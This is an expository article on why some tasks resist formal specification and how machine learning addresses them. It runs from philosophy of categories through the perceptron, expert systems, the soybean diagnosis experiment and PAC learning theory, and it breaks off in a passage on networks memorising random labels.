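# Machine learning for problems that nobody can fully specify

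## What it means for a problem to lack a specification

Machine learning produces a computer program by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. Engineers use it when a task is easy to demonstrate but hard to define, such as recognising a face or detecting a pedestrian in a picture from a car's camera. A specification is a statement of what a program must do for every possible input. Tasks like these have no specification, which affects how people build the programs and how fully they can test them.

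Sorting a list of numbers has a complete specification. The output must contain the same items as the input, and each item must be no larger than the next. Both conditions are necessary. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the condition on order, and one that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the condition on contents. Together they leave exactly one right answer for every possible list. The specification is also formal, meaning that a machine could check it, by comparing neighbours and counting items. The same two conditions apply whichever of the many sorting methods a program uses.

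The question "does this picture show a pedestrian?" has no specification, though almost anyone can answer it at once. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from engineers and researchers in the aircraft, rail and car industries, illustrates the difficulty of writing one. Merriam-Webster defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which excludes people in wheelchairs, whom a car must also avoid. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" includes them, but it also includes the drivers of other cars. The dictionary then defines "person" using "human", which needs a definition too, and continuing this way never produces a condition that a computer could test. Any definition outside mathematics has this problem, as Delseny and colleagues concede, but it is worst where the concept is far removed from the data. A computer receives a colour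 picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels as three million numbers, and "human" is not defined in terms of those numbers.

People can still write a partial specification, which states some required properties of the output without covering every case. For example, a safety standard might require a car to brake for a dummy of a certain height at a certain speed, but not cover a child half hidden behind a parked van.

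### Examples in place of a rule

The target is the correspondence between inputs and right answers that the builders want the system to learn. Here, it pairs every picture the camera might take with either "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". Nobody can write the target down, but people can judge one picture at a time, and machine learning uses those judgements. An example is a picture together with its label, the answer recorded for it. The label usually comes from a person, called the annotator.

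Delseny and colleagues write the training set of examples as S = {(xᵢ, uᵢ)}, where xᵢ is a picture and uᵢ is its label. They write the program as a function h_θ, whose behaviour depends on a list of adjustable numbers θ. Training is the search for values of θ that bring the function's answers close to the labels. Typically, the training procedure runs the program on some pictures, measures how far its answers are from the labels, adjusts θ slightly to reduce the gap, and repeats.

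A low error on the training pictures proves little. A program that stored every picture with its label and answered "no pedestrian" to everything else would make no mistakes in training but would be useless on the road. The builders want the program to generalise, which means giving right answers on inputs that were not used in training. They estimate how well it does this with a held-out test, on examples that come from the same source as the training examples but play no part in training. If the program's answers differ from the labels on 300 of 10,000 held-out pictures, its error rate on the test is 3 per cent. By the usual statistical margin, the rate for all pictures from that source is within about a third of a percentage point of this figure.

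A test estimates the error rate only for inputs like the ones it contains, so a test on pictures of sunny streets gives no error rate for snowy ones. The test also counts disagreements with the annotators' labels, and a disagreement shows that the model is wrong about the target only if the label is right.

Delseny and colleagues conclude that engineers should treat the dataset as part of the specification, because for some functions the data may be the only way to express the intent. They would hold it to the same standards as written requirements, including completeness. This is sensible for people who have to certify an aircraft, but a dataset cannot be complete in the strict sense. The two conditions on sorting determine the answer for every possible list, whereas a million labelled pictures determine the answers only for those pictures. A dataset is therefore a partial specification,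 and the training procedure determines how the model answers for other inputs.

### Unspoken, incomplete and unsettled rules

A poorly specified problem is a task that has no complete specification. It can lack one for different reasons, and the reason determines whether more examples will help.

The rule may be unspoken, meaning that people agree on the cases but cannot state the rule they use. Everyone would call an adult walking over a crossing in daylight a pedestrian. If asked how they know, people might mention legs or an upright posture, but a shop-window mannequin also has these, and a long coat or a parked car can hide them. Labels are a good substitute for an unspoken rule because competent annotators will give much the same answers.

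An incomplete rule is one that people formed without considering some of the cases. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) imagines someone who says "Shew the children a game," finds the children learning to gamble with dice, and objects, "I didn't mean that sort of game." The speaker surely didn't need to have thought of excluding dice when giving the order, and rejected them without hesitation despite having no rule about them. The dictionary's definition omits the wheelchair user in a similar way, and readers correct the omission as soon as someone mentions it. Labeling more familiar cases does not complete such a rule, because somebody has to come across the missing case and decide it.

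The rule is unsettled when people have considered the case and still disagree, or when they can record only a stand-in for the target. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) gave thirty students 540 pairs of an item and a category, asked whether each item belonged, and repeated the questions in a second session. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They split over bookends, and on items of that kind the same student often gave opposite answers in the two sessions. A single label for bookends thus depends on who gave it and on which day. As an example of a stand-in, a hospital can record what it spent on a patient but not how much care the patient needed, and a program trained on spending learns to predict spending. Extra labels will measure the disagreement or the stand-in more exactly, but they will not settle the rule.

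One task can contain all of these. Pedestrian detection is unspoken in ordinary cases and incomplete in unusual ones, such as when someone is lying in the road or riding on another person's shoulders. It is probably also unsettled in a few cases, since annotators could reasonably disagree about whether a cyclist standing astride a bicycle at a red light is a pedestrian.

### Why everyday categories resist definition

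In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell," and he called such knowledge tacit. For example, a person can recognize a friend's face in a crowd of thousands but be unable to describe its features well enough for a stranger to do the same.

In 2014 the economist David Autor named this "Polanyi's paradox", in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, and used it to explain why jobs had grown at the top and bottom of the pay scale. Computers had taken over work that programmers could write out as a sequence of steps, much of it clerical or repetitive factory work in the middle of the scale. They had made less headway with professional work that needs judgement and persuasion, or with manual work such as cleaning, which needs sight and constant adjustment. Autor also doubted that learning from examples would remove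 the obstacle entirely. An object is a chair because people build it for sitting on, and a program that compares pictures might never infer that purpose.

Polanyi's paradox also applies to some problems that have a specification. Strong players of the board game Go cannot fully explain how they choose a move, but the rules determine who has won any finished game, and a machine can apply them. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, its builders had no written procedure for good play, but they did have an exact definition of winning. People cannot write down a procedure for recognizing pedestrians or a test for whether an answer is right.

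Wittgenstein doubted that there is always a rule to find, whereas Polanyi's slogan may suggest that one exists in the head and could be drawn out with enough patience. His example was the word "game". Chess has a winner and a loser, patience has no opponent, and a child throwing a ball against a wall neither wins nor loses. He urged readers to look for a feature that all games share, and said they would find instead a network of overlapping similarities, like the build, gait and eye colour that recur among relatives. He called these "family resemblances". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein* treats the passage as his clearest rejection of definitions by necessary and sufficient conditions, that is, by a list of features that every member of a category has and that nothing outside it has in full. McGinn, in *Family Resemblance*, thinks the notion misconceived and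 would drop it, but does not dispute the point that matters for specification, which is that only various similarities unite games.

Anyone can draw a boundary for a special purpose, such as defining a "pace" as 75 centimetres. But Wittgenstein would not accept a sharp boundary as the one he had always had in mind, because he had none in mind. If he is right, an engineer who writes a definition of "pedestrian" is creating a new concept close to the one people already used, not uncovering that concept, and the two will differ in some cases.

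The psychologists Rosch and Mervis (1975) tested this idea in *Family Resemblances*. They chose six categories, including furniture, vehicles and fruit, with twenty members each. They then gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. In four of the categories, only one attribute belonged to all twenty members, and in the other two, none did. The attribute common to all fruit was "you eat it", which also applies to other foods. Rosch and Mervis scored each item by counting how many members of its category shared each of its attributes and adding up the counts. These scores correlated strongly with other people's ratings of how typical each item was, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The five most typical pieces of furniture (chair, sofa, table, dresser and desk) had thirteen attributes in common, while the five least typical, which included the vase and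 the telephone, had two.

Those figures may also explain why people feel so sure that a definition exists. Students who heard the results tended to insist that members of a category must share many features, even when they could not name one without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis suggest that the name of a category brings its best examples to mind, and those examples do have a lot in common.

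The result is weaker for "chair" than for "furniture". When Rosch and Mervis repeated the exercise with pictures of chairs, cars and other everyday objects, they found many more attributes common to all members, although typicality still correlated with the shared attributes (0.81 for chairs). They used only pictures that clearly showed a chair, so the experiment does not cover doubtful cases. They also grant that an ingenious philosopher can always invent a definition. Their evidence is about what ordinary people can report, and an attribute such as "has legs" does not specify a test on three million numbers.

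Hampton studied doubtful category members in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (1998) by reanalysing judgements that McCloskey and Glucksberg had collected. The more typical an item was of a category, the more likely people were to count it as a member, and this relationship followed a fairly regular curve. There were systematic departures from the curve, some of which Hampton traced to unfamiliar items and to associations unrelated to membership. Similarity to the typical case therefore accounts for much but not all of the pattern.

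A category without a definition can still have plenty of structure, which Rosch and Mervis describe in terms that suit a computer. The validity of a cue is the number of times it occurs with the category divided by the total number of times it occurs. If 80 of every 100 upright, two-legged shapes in street pictures were pedestrians, and the rest statues and posters, the cue would have a validity of 0.8. Many cues together can be reliable even if none has a validity of 1, and a program can estimate these validities from labelled examples without anyone stating a rule. Rosch and Mervis also report that chairs resemble one another both in shape and in the movements people make when using them. An object's appearance is therefore evidence of what it is for, which partly addresses Autor's worry about purpose.

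Examples cannot fully determine the concept they are meant to teach, however many there are. Wittgenstein asks what shape a sample of the colour green should be. If it is rectangular, a learner could take it for a sample of a green rectangle. Similarly, if every pedestrian in a training set stands on a striped crossing, the labels fit "pedestrian" and "striped crossing" equally well. A training procedure is called an underspecified pipeline if it can return several models with equal held-out scores but different behaviour elsewhere. This is a property of the procedure, not of the problem. Sorting has a complete specification, but an underspecified pipeline could still produce a program that learned sorting from examples.

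## 1958 to 1983: rules written by hand and rules learned from cases

In the 1960s many researchers in artificial intelligence expected that programmers could write down how to recognise an object if they broke the job into small enough steps. In July 1966 Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote a memo called *The Summer Vision Project*, which planned such a job for a group of summer workers. Their programs would divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe the shape and surface of each region, and then name each object by matching it against a list of known ones. In July the pictures would show balls, bricks and cylinders on a plain background, with no overlap between objects. In August the group would move on to cigarette packets and batteries, and then to tools and cups.

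Papert chose the task partly because people could work on separate pieces of it. A programmer can describe a brick by its flat faces and straight edges, but cups are harder to describe this way because some have handles, some don't, and they look quite different from above. The summer's work did not produce a program that could name everyday objects, and researchers worked on the problem for decades.

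### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, had already proposed a machine that needed no written description of an object. He called it the perceptron in a 1958 paper of that name. His team's first purpose-built version, the Mark I, had a grid of 400 light sensors wired more or less at random to a layer of detectors. Each detector switched on when the signals reaching it were strong enough. Training left the wiring fixed and changed only the weights, the numbers that set how much each detector counted for or against an answer.

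Let xⱼ be 1 if detector j is on and 0 if it is off. The machine computes a score, s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where the w's are the weights and b is a constant that also changes in training. The answer y is 1 ("yes") if s is above zero and 0 ("no") otherwise. Rosenblatt tried several training rules. In modern notation, the best known of them changes the weights after each example, whose label is u, as follows:

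w ← w + (u − y)x and b ← b + (u − y)

If the answer is right, u − y is zero and nothing changes. Suppose a machine is learning to recognise a plus sign with two detectors, one for a vertical bar and one for a horizontal bar. Their weights are 1 and −2, and b is 0. A plus sign switches on both detectors, so the score is 1 − 2 + 0 = −1 and the machine wrongly answers "no". Since u − y = 1, the rule adds 1 to both weights and to b, which makes them 2, −1 and 1. The same picture now scores 2 and gets a "yes". However, a vertical bar alone would now score 3 and also get a "yes", so the next correction has to subtract. By 1962 Rosenblatt and others had proved that if some setting of the weights gets every training example right, the corrections eventually reach such a setting and stop.

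There may be no such setting. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Papert and his MIT colleague Marvin Minsky studied which patterns a machine of this kind can represent. One simple rule it cannot represent is "exactly one of the two bars is present". A blank picture must get a "no", so b ≤ 0. Each bar alone must get a "yes", so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Both bars together must get a "no", so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. Adding the two "yes" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the two "no" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These results contradict each other, so no amount of training will help. The pattern lies outside the machine's hypothesis class, the set of rules from which the learning method can choose.

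An extra detector that responds only to both bars together would solve this case, but somebody has to supply it. Minsky and Papert proved that some tasks need detectors connected to more points as the picture gets larger. To tell whether the number of lit points is odd, a perceptron needs at least one detector connected to every point. Deciding whether a figure is all in one piece also takes detectors that cover more and more points. A programmer can specify both tasks in a sentence, so the proofs are little evidence about whether a perceptron could learn to recognise a chair. Minsky and Papert also suspected that machines with several layers of learned weights would do no better, but they had no proof.

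### Expert systems and their bottleneck

During the 1970s researchers tried to write down the judgement of specialists in expert systems, programs that give advice by applying stored facts and rules. People called these programs "knowledge based" because their performance depends critically on the facts and rules of thumb that experts use (Stefik et al., 1982). MYCIN, a Stanford University program for diagnosing bacterial infections, had several hundred rules. One of them was that if an organism is Gram-positive and round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7 out of 1, that it is a streptococcus.

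*Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (Michie, 1985) describes how such a program runs. The program compares the "if" part of each rule with the facts it has stored about the case, selects one rule that matches, and carries out the "then" part. This may mean recording a conclusion, asking the user a question or offering advice. The program then starts again with the updated facts. If the user asks for a reason, it can display the rules that led to its answer.

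A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into coded rules. In 1977 Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, called this step the bottleneck of applied artificial intelligence. Michie recalls that experts were surprisingly confident that they could state their rules. Yet nearly ten years after the first laboratory demonstrations, he thought that ten or fewer systems were earning money. Tests at his Edinburgh laboratory convinced him that the more complex a skill is, the smaller the share of it that an expert can put into words. If so, tacit knowledge would limit expert systems most in the skills most worth copying.

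Michie proposed to get round the bottleneck by copying how experts train apprentices, which is mostly by showing them a graded series of cases. A program that could work out rules from cases, a process called induction, might acquire the skill in the same way. Scott (1983) likewise argued that the main practical use of machine learning would be to acquire knowledge that people cannot readily formalise. Michie also had a commercial interest in the idea. Bratko and Michie disclose in *Some comments on rule induction* that he was a director of the company behind Expert-Ease, a rule-induction package for personal computers.

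### The soybean experiment

The evidence that Michie relied on most came from the University of Illinois, where researchers compared rules written by hand with rules learned from cases on the same task. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes the resulting expert system, PLANT/ds, which covered 17 common soybean diseases. The user described a plant using 41 descriptors, such as the month, the rainfall, the condition of the leaves and the colour of any canker on the stem. The team chose descriptors that mattered for diagnosis and that a grower could judge without special training or a microscope.

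The team wrote one set of rules from plant pathologists' accounts of how they make a diagnosis. The rule for powdery mildew has two parts:

- **Significant signs (weight 0.8):** the month is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and mildew is growing on their upper surface.
- **Confirmatory signs (weight 0.2):** rainfall is below normal, and the temperature is normal or higher.

PLANT/ds takes the average for each part and combines the two averages using the weights. In one example from the report, a plant has mildew on the upper surface of abnormal leaves in August, after normal rainfall and temperatures. All the significant signs of powdery mildew are present but only one of the two confirmatory signs is, so its score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Downy mildew scores 0.79 for the same plant. The program names powdery mildew first and adds downy mildew as an alternative because the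 scores differ by less than 0.2. If the mildew were on the lower surface, the score for powdery mildew would fall to 0.64, just under the minimum of 0.65 for a diagnosis, and the score for downy mildew would rise to 0.9.

A program produced the other set of rules from a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed. Its method, called AQ, looks for combinations of conditions that cover every training case of a disease and no case of any other. Many combinations usually pass this test, so the user also sets a criterion for choosing among them, as Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues, in *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15* (1986), explain. The induced rule for purple seed stain accepts either of two descriptions:

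- The density of plants, their height and the size of their seeds are normal, rainfall is not below normal, the damage is minor, any leaf spots lack yellow halos, and the seeds are abnormal and discoloured.
- The leaves and the size of the seeds are normal, but the seeds are abnormal.

The second description does not mention any discolouration. It presumably separated purple seed stain from the other diseases in the training cases, but it would also fit a plant whose seeds were abnormal for a reason not covered by those cases. A pathologist would be unlikely to describe the disease this way.

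Michalski and colleagues ran both sets of rules on 340 cases.

| | Rules from pathologists' accounts | Rules induced from cases |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis first or among the alternatives | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis given | 2.1% | 0% |
| Alternative diagnoses per case | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The induced rules put the right disease first in about 332 cases, compared with 244 for the pathologists' rules. The second row is less impressive than it looks, because the program usually offered several diagnoses. Uhrik (1982), in *PLANT/ds Revisited*, found that the program handled incomplete data badly with either set of rules, which matters if a grower cannot answer every question.

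### Pathologists' rules against pathologists' judgement

The induced rules agreed with expert diagnoses more often, by 26 percentage points, than the rules written from experts' own accounts did. That gap is a rough measure of how much was lost when experts explained their judgements and those explanations were written as rules. The experiment did not show that the program was better than a pathologist at diagnosing plants, because pathologists had supplied the diagnoses it learned from.

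The engineers may have caused some of that loss. They assumed the weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and they chose the minimum scores and the methods of combining conditions by experiment, separately for each set of rules. More work on the written rules could also narrow the gap. Michie reports that in an earlier version of the test, from 1976, the pathologist Barry Jacobsen's rules were right on 83 per cent of new cases and the induced rules on more than 99 per cent. Jacobsen then revised his rules with the computer's help and reached 93 per cent. He later adopted the machine's rules as his reference material, which suggests that he found them sensible as well as accurate.

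The way the team divided the cases probably helped the induced rules. According to the textbook *Data Mining* by Ian Witten and Eibe Frank (2005), the researchers picked about 300 training cases to be as different from one another as possible and tested on the rest. The test cases were new to the program, but they differed systematically from the training cases, unlike in a usual held-out test. A training set chosen for variety covers the unusual plants, so the remaining plants are more likely to resemble something in it. All the cases also came from one collection, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the rules would work in another region or an unusual season.

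Published accounts differ on the size of the experiment. Michie gives 19 diseases, 35 descriptors, 307 training cases and 376 test cases for the 1976 version. Mooney (1990) notes that a 1980 paper by Michalski and Chilausky covers only 15 diseases, also with 35 descriptors. The four extra diseases, which include two kinds of herbicide damage, are listed last in the public copy of the data, Michalski and Chilausky's *Soybean (Large)*. Without them, 340 test cases remain, the same number as in the 1983 report, so the 1983 percentages probably come from the 15-disease test, although the system described alongside them had grown to 17 diseases and 41 descriptors. The other 1980 paper on the work, reprinted in a journal as Michalski and Chilausky (1999), *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples*, also reports that the induced rules did better.

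*Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) passes on a 1991 note by Marion Edwards, who ran into errors in the data and could not reproduce the published scores for the pathologists' rules from the public files. In 144 cases the stem was recorded as normal even though the plant had fallen over, probably because someone had swapped the codes for "yes" and "no". Two of the written rules also conflicted with the data. The rule for rhizoctonia root rot required below-normal rainfall, but rainfall was above normal in all ten test cases. For phyllosticta leaf spot, the written rule required normal or higher rainfall and the induced rule normal or lower. The public file supported the induced rule, while another file from Michalski's group supported the pathologists' rule.

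Mooney believed that the public files were the original data, but Bloedorn said that they were not, so these errors may not have affected the published figures. Errors like these can still bias any comparison of this kind. If the same recording error runs through the training and test cases, a program can learn the error and score well by repeating it, while a pathologist who describes real plants correctly will lose marks.

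### The part that the program learned

At most, the program learned the last step of the diagnosis. Pathologists had already named the diseases and diagnosed the training cases, and people had reduced each plant to a short list of descriptors. Someone also had to look at a leaf and decide whether it was "abnormal", and nobody had specified how to make that judgement. Rosenblatt's perceptron similarly learned only the last step, since its detectors were fixed before training. Programs that learned their own descriptors from the pixels of ordinary photographs came much later.

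B. P. Bloomfield asked why experts who cannot explain their skill should be any better at choosing training cases. Bratko and Michie reply that experience regularly shows that they are, and cite the soybean result. Their reply is fair where experts have already diagnosed hundreds of cases as part of their work. Bloomfield also objected that induction cannot find a complete solution if the descriptors are inadequate. Bratko and Michie concede this, and add that rules written by hand have the same limit.

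The 1986 tests by Michalski's group show the limit. The group divided medical records at random and used 70 per cent for training. To predict whether breast cancer would return within five years, the program had nine facts about each of 286 patients, which the group knew were not enough to separate the two outcomes. The induced rules were right for 60 to 68 per cent of the test patients, depending on how far the group simplified them, and five specialists averaged 64 per cent. In locating a primary tumour among 22 possible sites, the best version of the rules reached 41 per cent and four cancer specialists 42 per cent. The correct answers in these tests came from what had happened to the patients, so doctors could be wrong too, and the program did about as well as they did.

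## 1984 to 1997: the theory of learning without a written rule

The soybean tests measured how well learned rules performed, but gave no way to predict how many cases a program would need or how many mistakes it would make. Proving a program correct normally means comparing it with a specification, which a poorly specified problem lacks. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, the Harvard computer scientist Leslie Valiant (1984) avoided this difficulty by treating the target as an unknown member of a known set of rules. Someone still has to name a set that contains the target, but doesn't have to write down the target itself.

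Valiant counted a program as learned if a machine acquired it by any means other than explicit programming. One of his examples was recognising tables, which people learn to do but find hard to explain. He also imagined a robot that can recognise elephants and teaches other robots to recognise them by exclaiming "elephant" whenever one appears.

The simplest version of his method works by elimination. Suppose the robots can detect 20 yes/no features, such as "has a trunk" and "has wings", and an elephant is anything that meets certain conditions on them. The learner starts with all 40 possible conditions, including contradictory pairs such as "has wings" and "has no wings". Each time the teacher points out an elephant, the learner removes every condition it fails. Conditions that every elephant meets stay on the list, so the learner never mistakes anything else for an elephant. It may still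 reject an unusual elephant if its list is too strict.

The learner can delete conditions at most 40 times. As long as its list wrongly rejects more than 1 per cent of elephants, each new elephant has a better than 1 per cent chance of causing another deletion. Valiant proved that 2h(S + ln h) examples are enough. Here S is the largest possible number of deletions, and 1/h is both the share of elephants that the finished list may wrongly reject and the allowed chance that it rejects more. With S = 40 and h = 100, about 8,900 elephants are enough.

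Valiant also required the learner to finish in a feasible number of steps, which rules out some targets that are easy to compute. An encryption program can be short and fast, but anyone who could learn it from examples would have broken the code. He therefore expected that teachers would have to build complicated concepts out of simpler ones, "in the manner of a programmer".

### Probably approximately correct

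Other researchers later named this kind of guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, state it with separate limits for the two ways of falling short. The error of a rule h is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a new case from the same source as the training examples. The builders choose ε, the largest error they will accept, and δ, the largest chance they will accept of getting a rule worse than that. A method learns a class of rules in the PAC sense if, given enough examples, it satisfies

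Pr[error(h) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

for every target in the class and every source of examples. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. No method can make δ zero in general, because a random sample may happen to be unrepresentative. Every elephant in it could be a calf.

The number of examples needed is easiest to find for a finite hypothesis class H, which contains |H| rules. Assume that one of them matches the target exactly, and that the learner picks any rule that agrees with all m training examples. Take a single bad rule, meaning one with an error above ε. The chance that it agrees with one random example is less than 1 − ε. The chance that it agrees with m independent examples is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no larger than δ and taking logarithms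 gives

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Suppose H contains 2¹⁰⁰ rules, which is more than 10³⁰. With ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives (69.3 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 7,400 examples. The number is so small because it depends on the logarithm of the number of rules, so doubling the number of rules adds only about 69 examples. Cutting δ from one in a hundred to one in a million adds about 920, while halving ε doubles the total.

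These counts are sufficient, but a particular learner might need far fewer examples. In the elephant problem, a rule can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so there are 3²⁰ rules without contradictory conditions. The counting formula then gives about 2,700 examples, less than a third of the number from Valiant's formula, although both results are correct.

Counting rules doesn't work for a perceptron, because its weights can take infinitely many values. Blumer and colleagues replaced the count with the VC dimension, a measure that the Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had introduced earlier. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. It is 3 for a perceptron with two inputs, since no setting of the weights produces the "exactly one of the two bars" labelling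 of four points. Blumer and colleagues proved that, leaving aside computing time, a class is learnable in the PAC sense if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

Their example was "medium build", which they defined for men as a weight of 150 to 185 pounds and a height of 5 feet 4 inches to 6 feet. A learner that does not know these limits can plot men by weight and height and draw the smallest upright rectangle around those whom someone has labelled medium. A direct argument shows that (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough, or about 2,400 for the same ε and δ. The general formula based on the VC dimension, which is 4 for such rectangles, gives about 33,100 because its proof is looser.

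### When no rule fits perfectly

So far, the assumption has been that some rule in H matches the target exactly. Nobody can know whether this is true for recognising pedestrians, and if two annotators label the same picture differently, no rule can match both. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, removed the assumption, building on David Haussler's 1992 framework. They called this learning "agnostic" because the designer gives up the belief that the target has a simple explanation. The learner only has to come within ε of the best rule in the class. If that rule is wrong on 20 per cent of cases and ε is 0.01, the learner can be wrong on at most 21 per cent.

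The natural method is to pick the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training examples. This works if every rule's error rate in training is close to its true error. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the two differ by more than ε/2 for a given rule is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Multiplying by |H| and requiring the result to be no larger than δ gives

m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ).

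With that many examples, it is probable that the chosen rule's error on the examples is at most ε/2 below its true error and that the best rule's is at most ε/2 above its true error. The chosen rule's true error is then within ε of the best rule's. For 2¹⁰⁰ rules and ε = δ = 0.01, this takes about 1.5 million examples, roughly 200 times as many as before.

The increase comes from replacing 1/ε with 1/ε². When a perfect rule exists, a learner can reject any other rule after one mistake, and a rule that is wrong 1 per cent of the time will probably make a mistake within a few hundred examples. If even the best rule makes mistakes, the learner has to tell an error rate of 20 per cent from one of 21 per cent, which takes tens of thousands of examples.

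Finding the best rule can also take too much computation. Kearns and colleagues gave strong evidence of this even for plain lists of conditions like the elephant rule. Valiant's method of striking out conditions fails once the labels contain mistakes. If the teacher once calls a rhinoceros an elephant, the learner strikes out "has a trunk" and never restores it.

### Why examples alone are never enough

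All these guarantees depend on a class of rules that somebody chose. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) use bowls of oatmeal to show what happens without such a choice. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A rule labels each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

Suppose someone has tasted five of the eight kinds. The other three can have any combination of labels, so 2³ = 8 rules fit everything known so far. For each untasted kind, four of those rules predict "tasty" and four predict "not tasty". Tasting more kinds leaves fewer rules, but they still split evenly on each untasted kind. After seven kinds, two rules are left, one predicting "tasty" for the eighth and the other "not tasty".

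The PAC formula gives the same result on a larger scale. Twenty yes/no features produce about a million kinds of case. If H contains every possible rule for them, the formula gives a sample size of 73 million for ε = δ = 0.01. After that many examples, the learner would have seen practically every kind of case and could look up the answers.

Mitchell had already argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a learner needs some basis for choosing between rules besides their agreement with the examples. Researchers call this basis the learner's inductive bias. It can be a restriction on the rules a learner can represent, as in the perceptron, or a preference among rules, such as the criterion that users of the AQ program set for choosing among the rules that fitted their soybean cases.

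Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version of the oatmeal result, which became known as a "no free lunch" theorem. If every possible target counts equally, all learning methods have the same average error on cases outside the training set. For yes/no questions, that error is one half, the same as guessing. Engineers often choose between methods by cross-validation, testing each on examples held back from its training and keeping the one that does best. Averaged over all targets, keeping the one that does worst works equally well. The theorem applies when answers are scored only as right or wrong. In an earlier working paper, Wolpert (1995) notes that some methods have an advantage under other measures, such as squared error.

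This is compatible with the PAC guarantees. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that giving all targets equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the labels already seen then carry no information about the rest. They conclude only that no method can learn from data alone. Many standard methods take examples and a class of rules as inputs, and the theory justifies them relative to that class.

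Both results can hold because the guarantee assumes that the class contains the target. If the target were picked at random from all the rules on 20 features, the guarantee would still be true, but that assumption would almost always be false. The chance that some rule in a class of 2¹⁰⁰ rules fit 7,400 random examples would be less than one in 2⁷⁰⁰⁰. In practice, learners often find a rule in a small class that fits, which is good evidence that the tasks people care about are not random picks.

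The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised the underlying problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. If that date is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Both descriptions fit all the examples, but they give different predictions for emeralds first examined after the date.

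Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the vocabulary one starts with. In ordinary English, only "grue" needs a date in its definition. Goodman showed the dependence with a second word, "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone brought up on "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", so for that person "green" is the word that needs a date. Goodman concluded that people are right to rely on "green" because they have used it in many past predictions. That reliance is an inductive bias, which does not come from observing emeralds.

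### Choosing a program from one example

Software that learns from a single example has to deal with this problem directly. Flash Fill in Microsoft Excel lets a user demonstrate a change to some text and then applies it to the remaining rows, which is called programming by example. Menon, Tamuz and colleagues (2013), in *A Machine Learning Framework for Programming by Example*, built a prototype for harder tasks.

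In one of these tasks, a user has a long list of Oscar winners with some names repeated, and wants each name listed once with a count. The user demonstrates this on five lines, in which Tom Hanks appears twice. Infinitely many programs turn those five lines into the desired result. One of them removes the fourth line, where the repeated name appears, whatever that line contains. Another ignores its input and always prints the same four names. A program like that may be the shortest one that fits, so simply preferring short programs could lead to a useless choice.

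Menon and colleagues used clues to rank the programs instead. If lines repeat in the input but not in the output, the program probably removes duplicates. If numbers appear only in the output, the program may count something. The system learns a weight for each clue, based on how reliable it is in other tasks for which the system has the right answer. It uses these weights to give each building block a probability, multiplies the probabilities of the blocks in a program, and tries the most probable programs first. It found the right program for the Oscar list in half a second, compared with 30 seconds for a search without the learned weights.

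The system's inductive bias therefore comes from what other people wanted in other tasks. This is a reasonable way to guess what a new user wants, but the guess will sometimes be wrong. Someone who did want to delete the fourth line of every list would have to supply another example.

### Networks that can memorise random labels

Neural networks with many layers of learned weights later challenged the theory. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training. One network, with about 1.65 million weights, learned from the true labels and classified every training picture and 86 per cent of the test pictures correctly. They then trained the same kind of network with random training labels. It still matched the label of every training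 picture, but it classified only 9.8 per cent of the test pictures correctly, about what guessing would achieve.

The result also held for a large collection, ImageNet, which has more than a million training pictures in 1,000 categories. A network learned 95 per cent of its random labels. Networks even learned the labels in CIFAR-10 when pure noise replaced the pictures.

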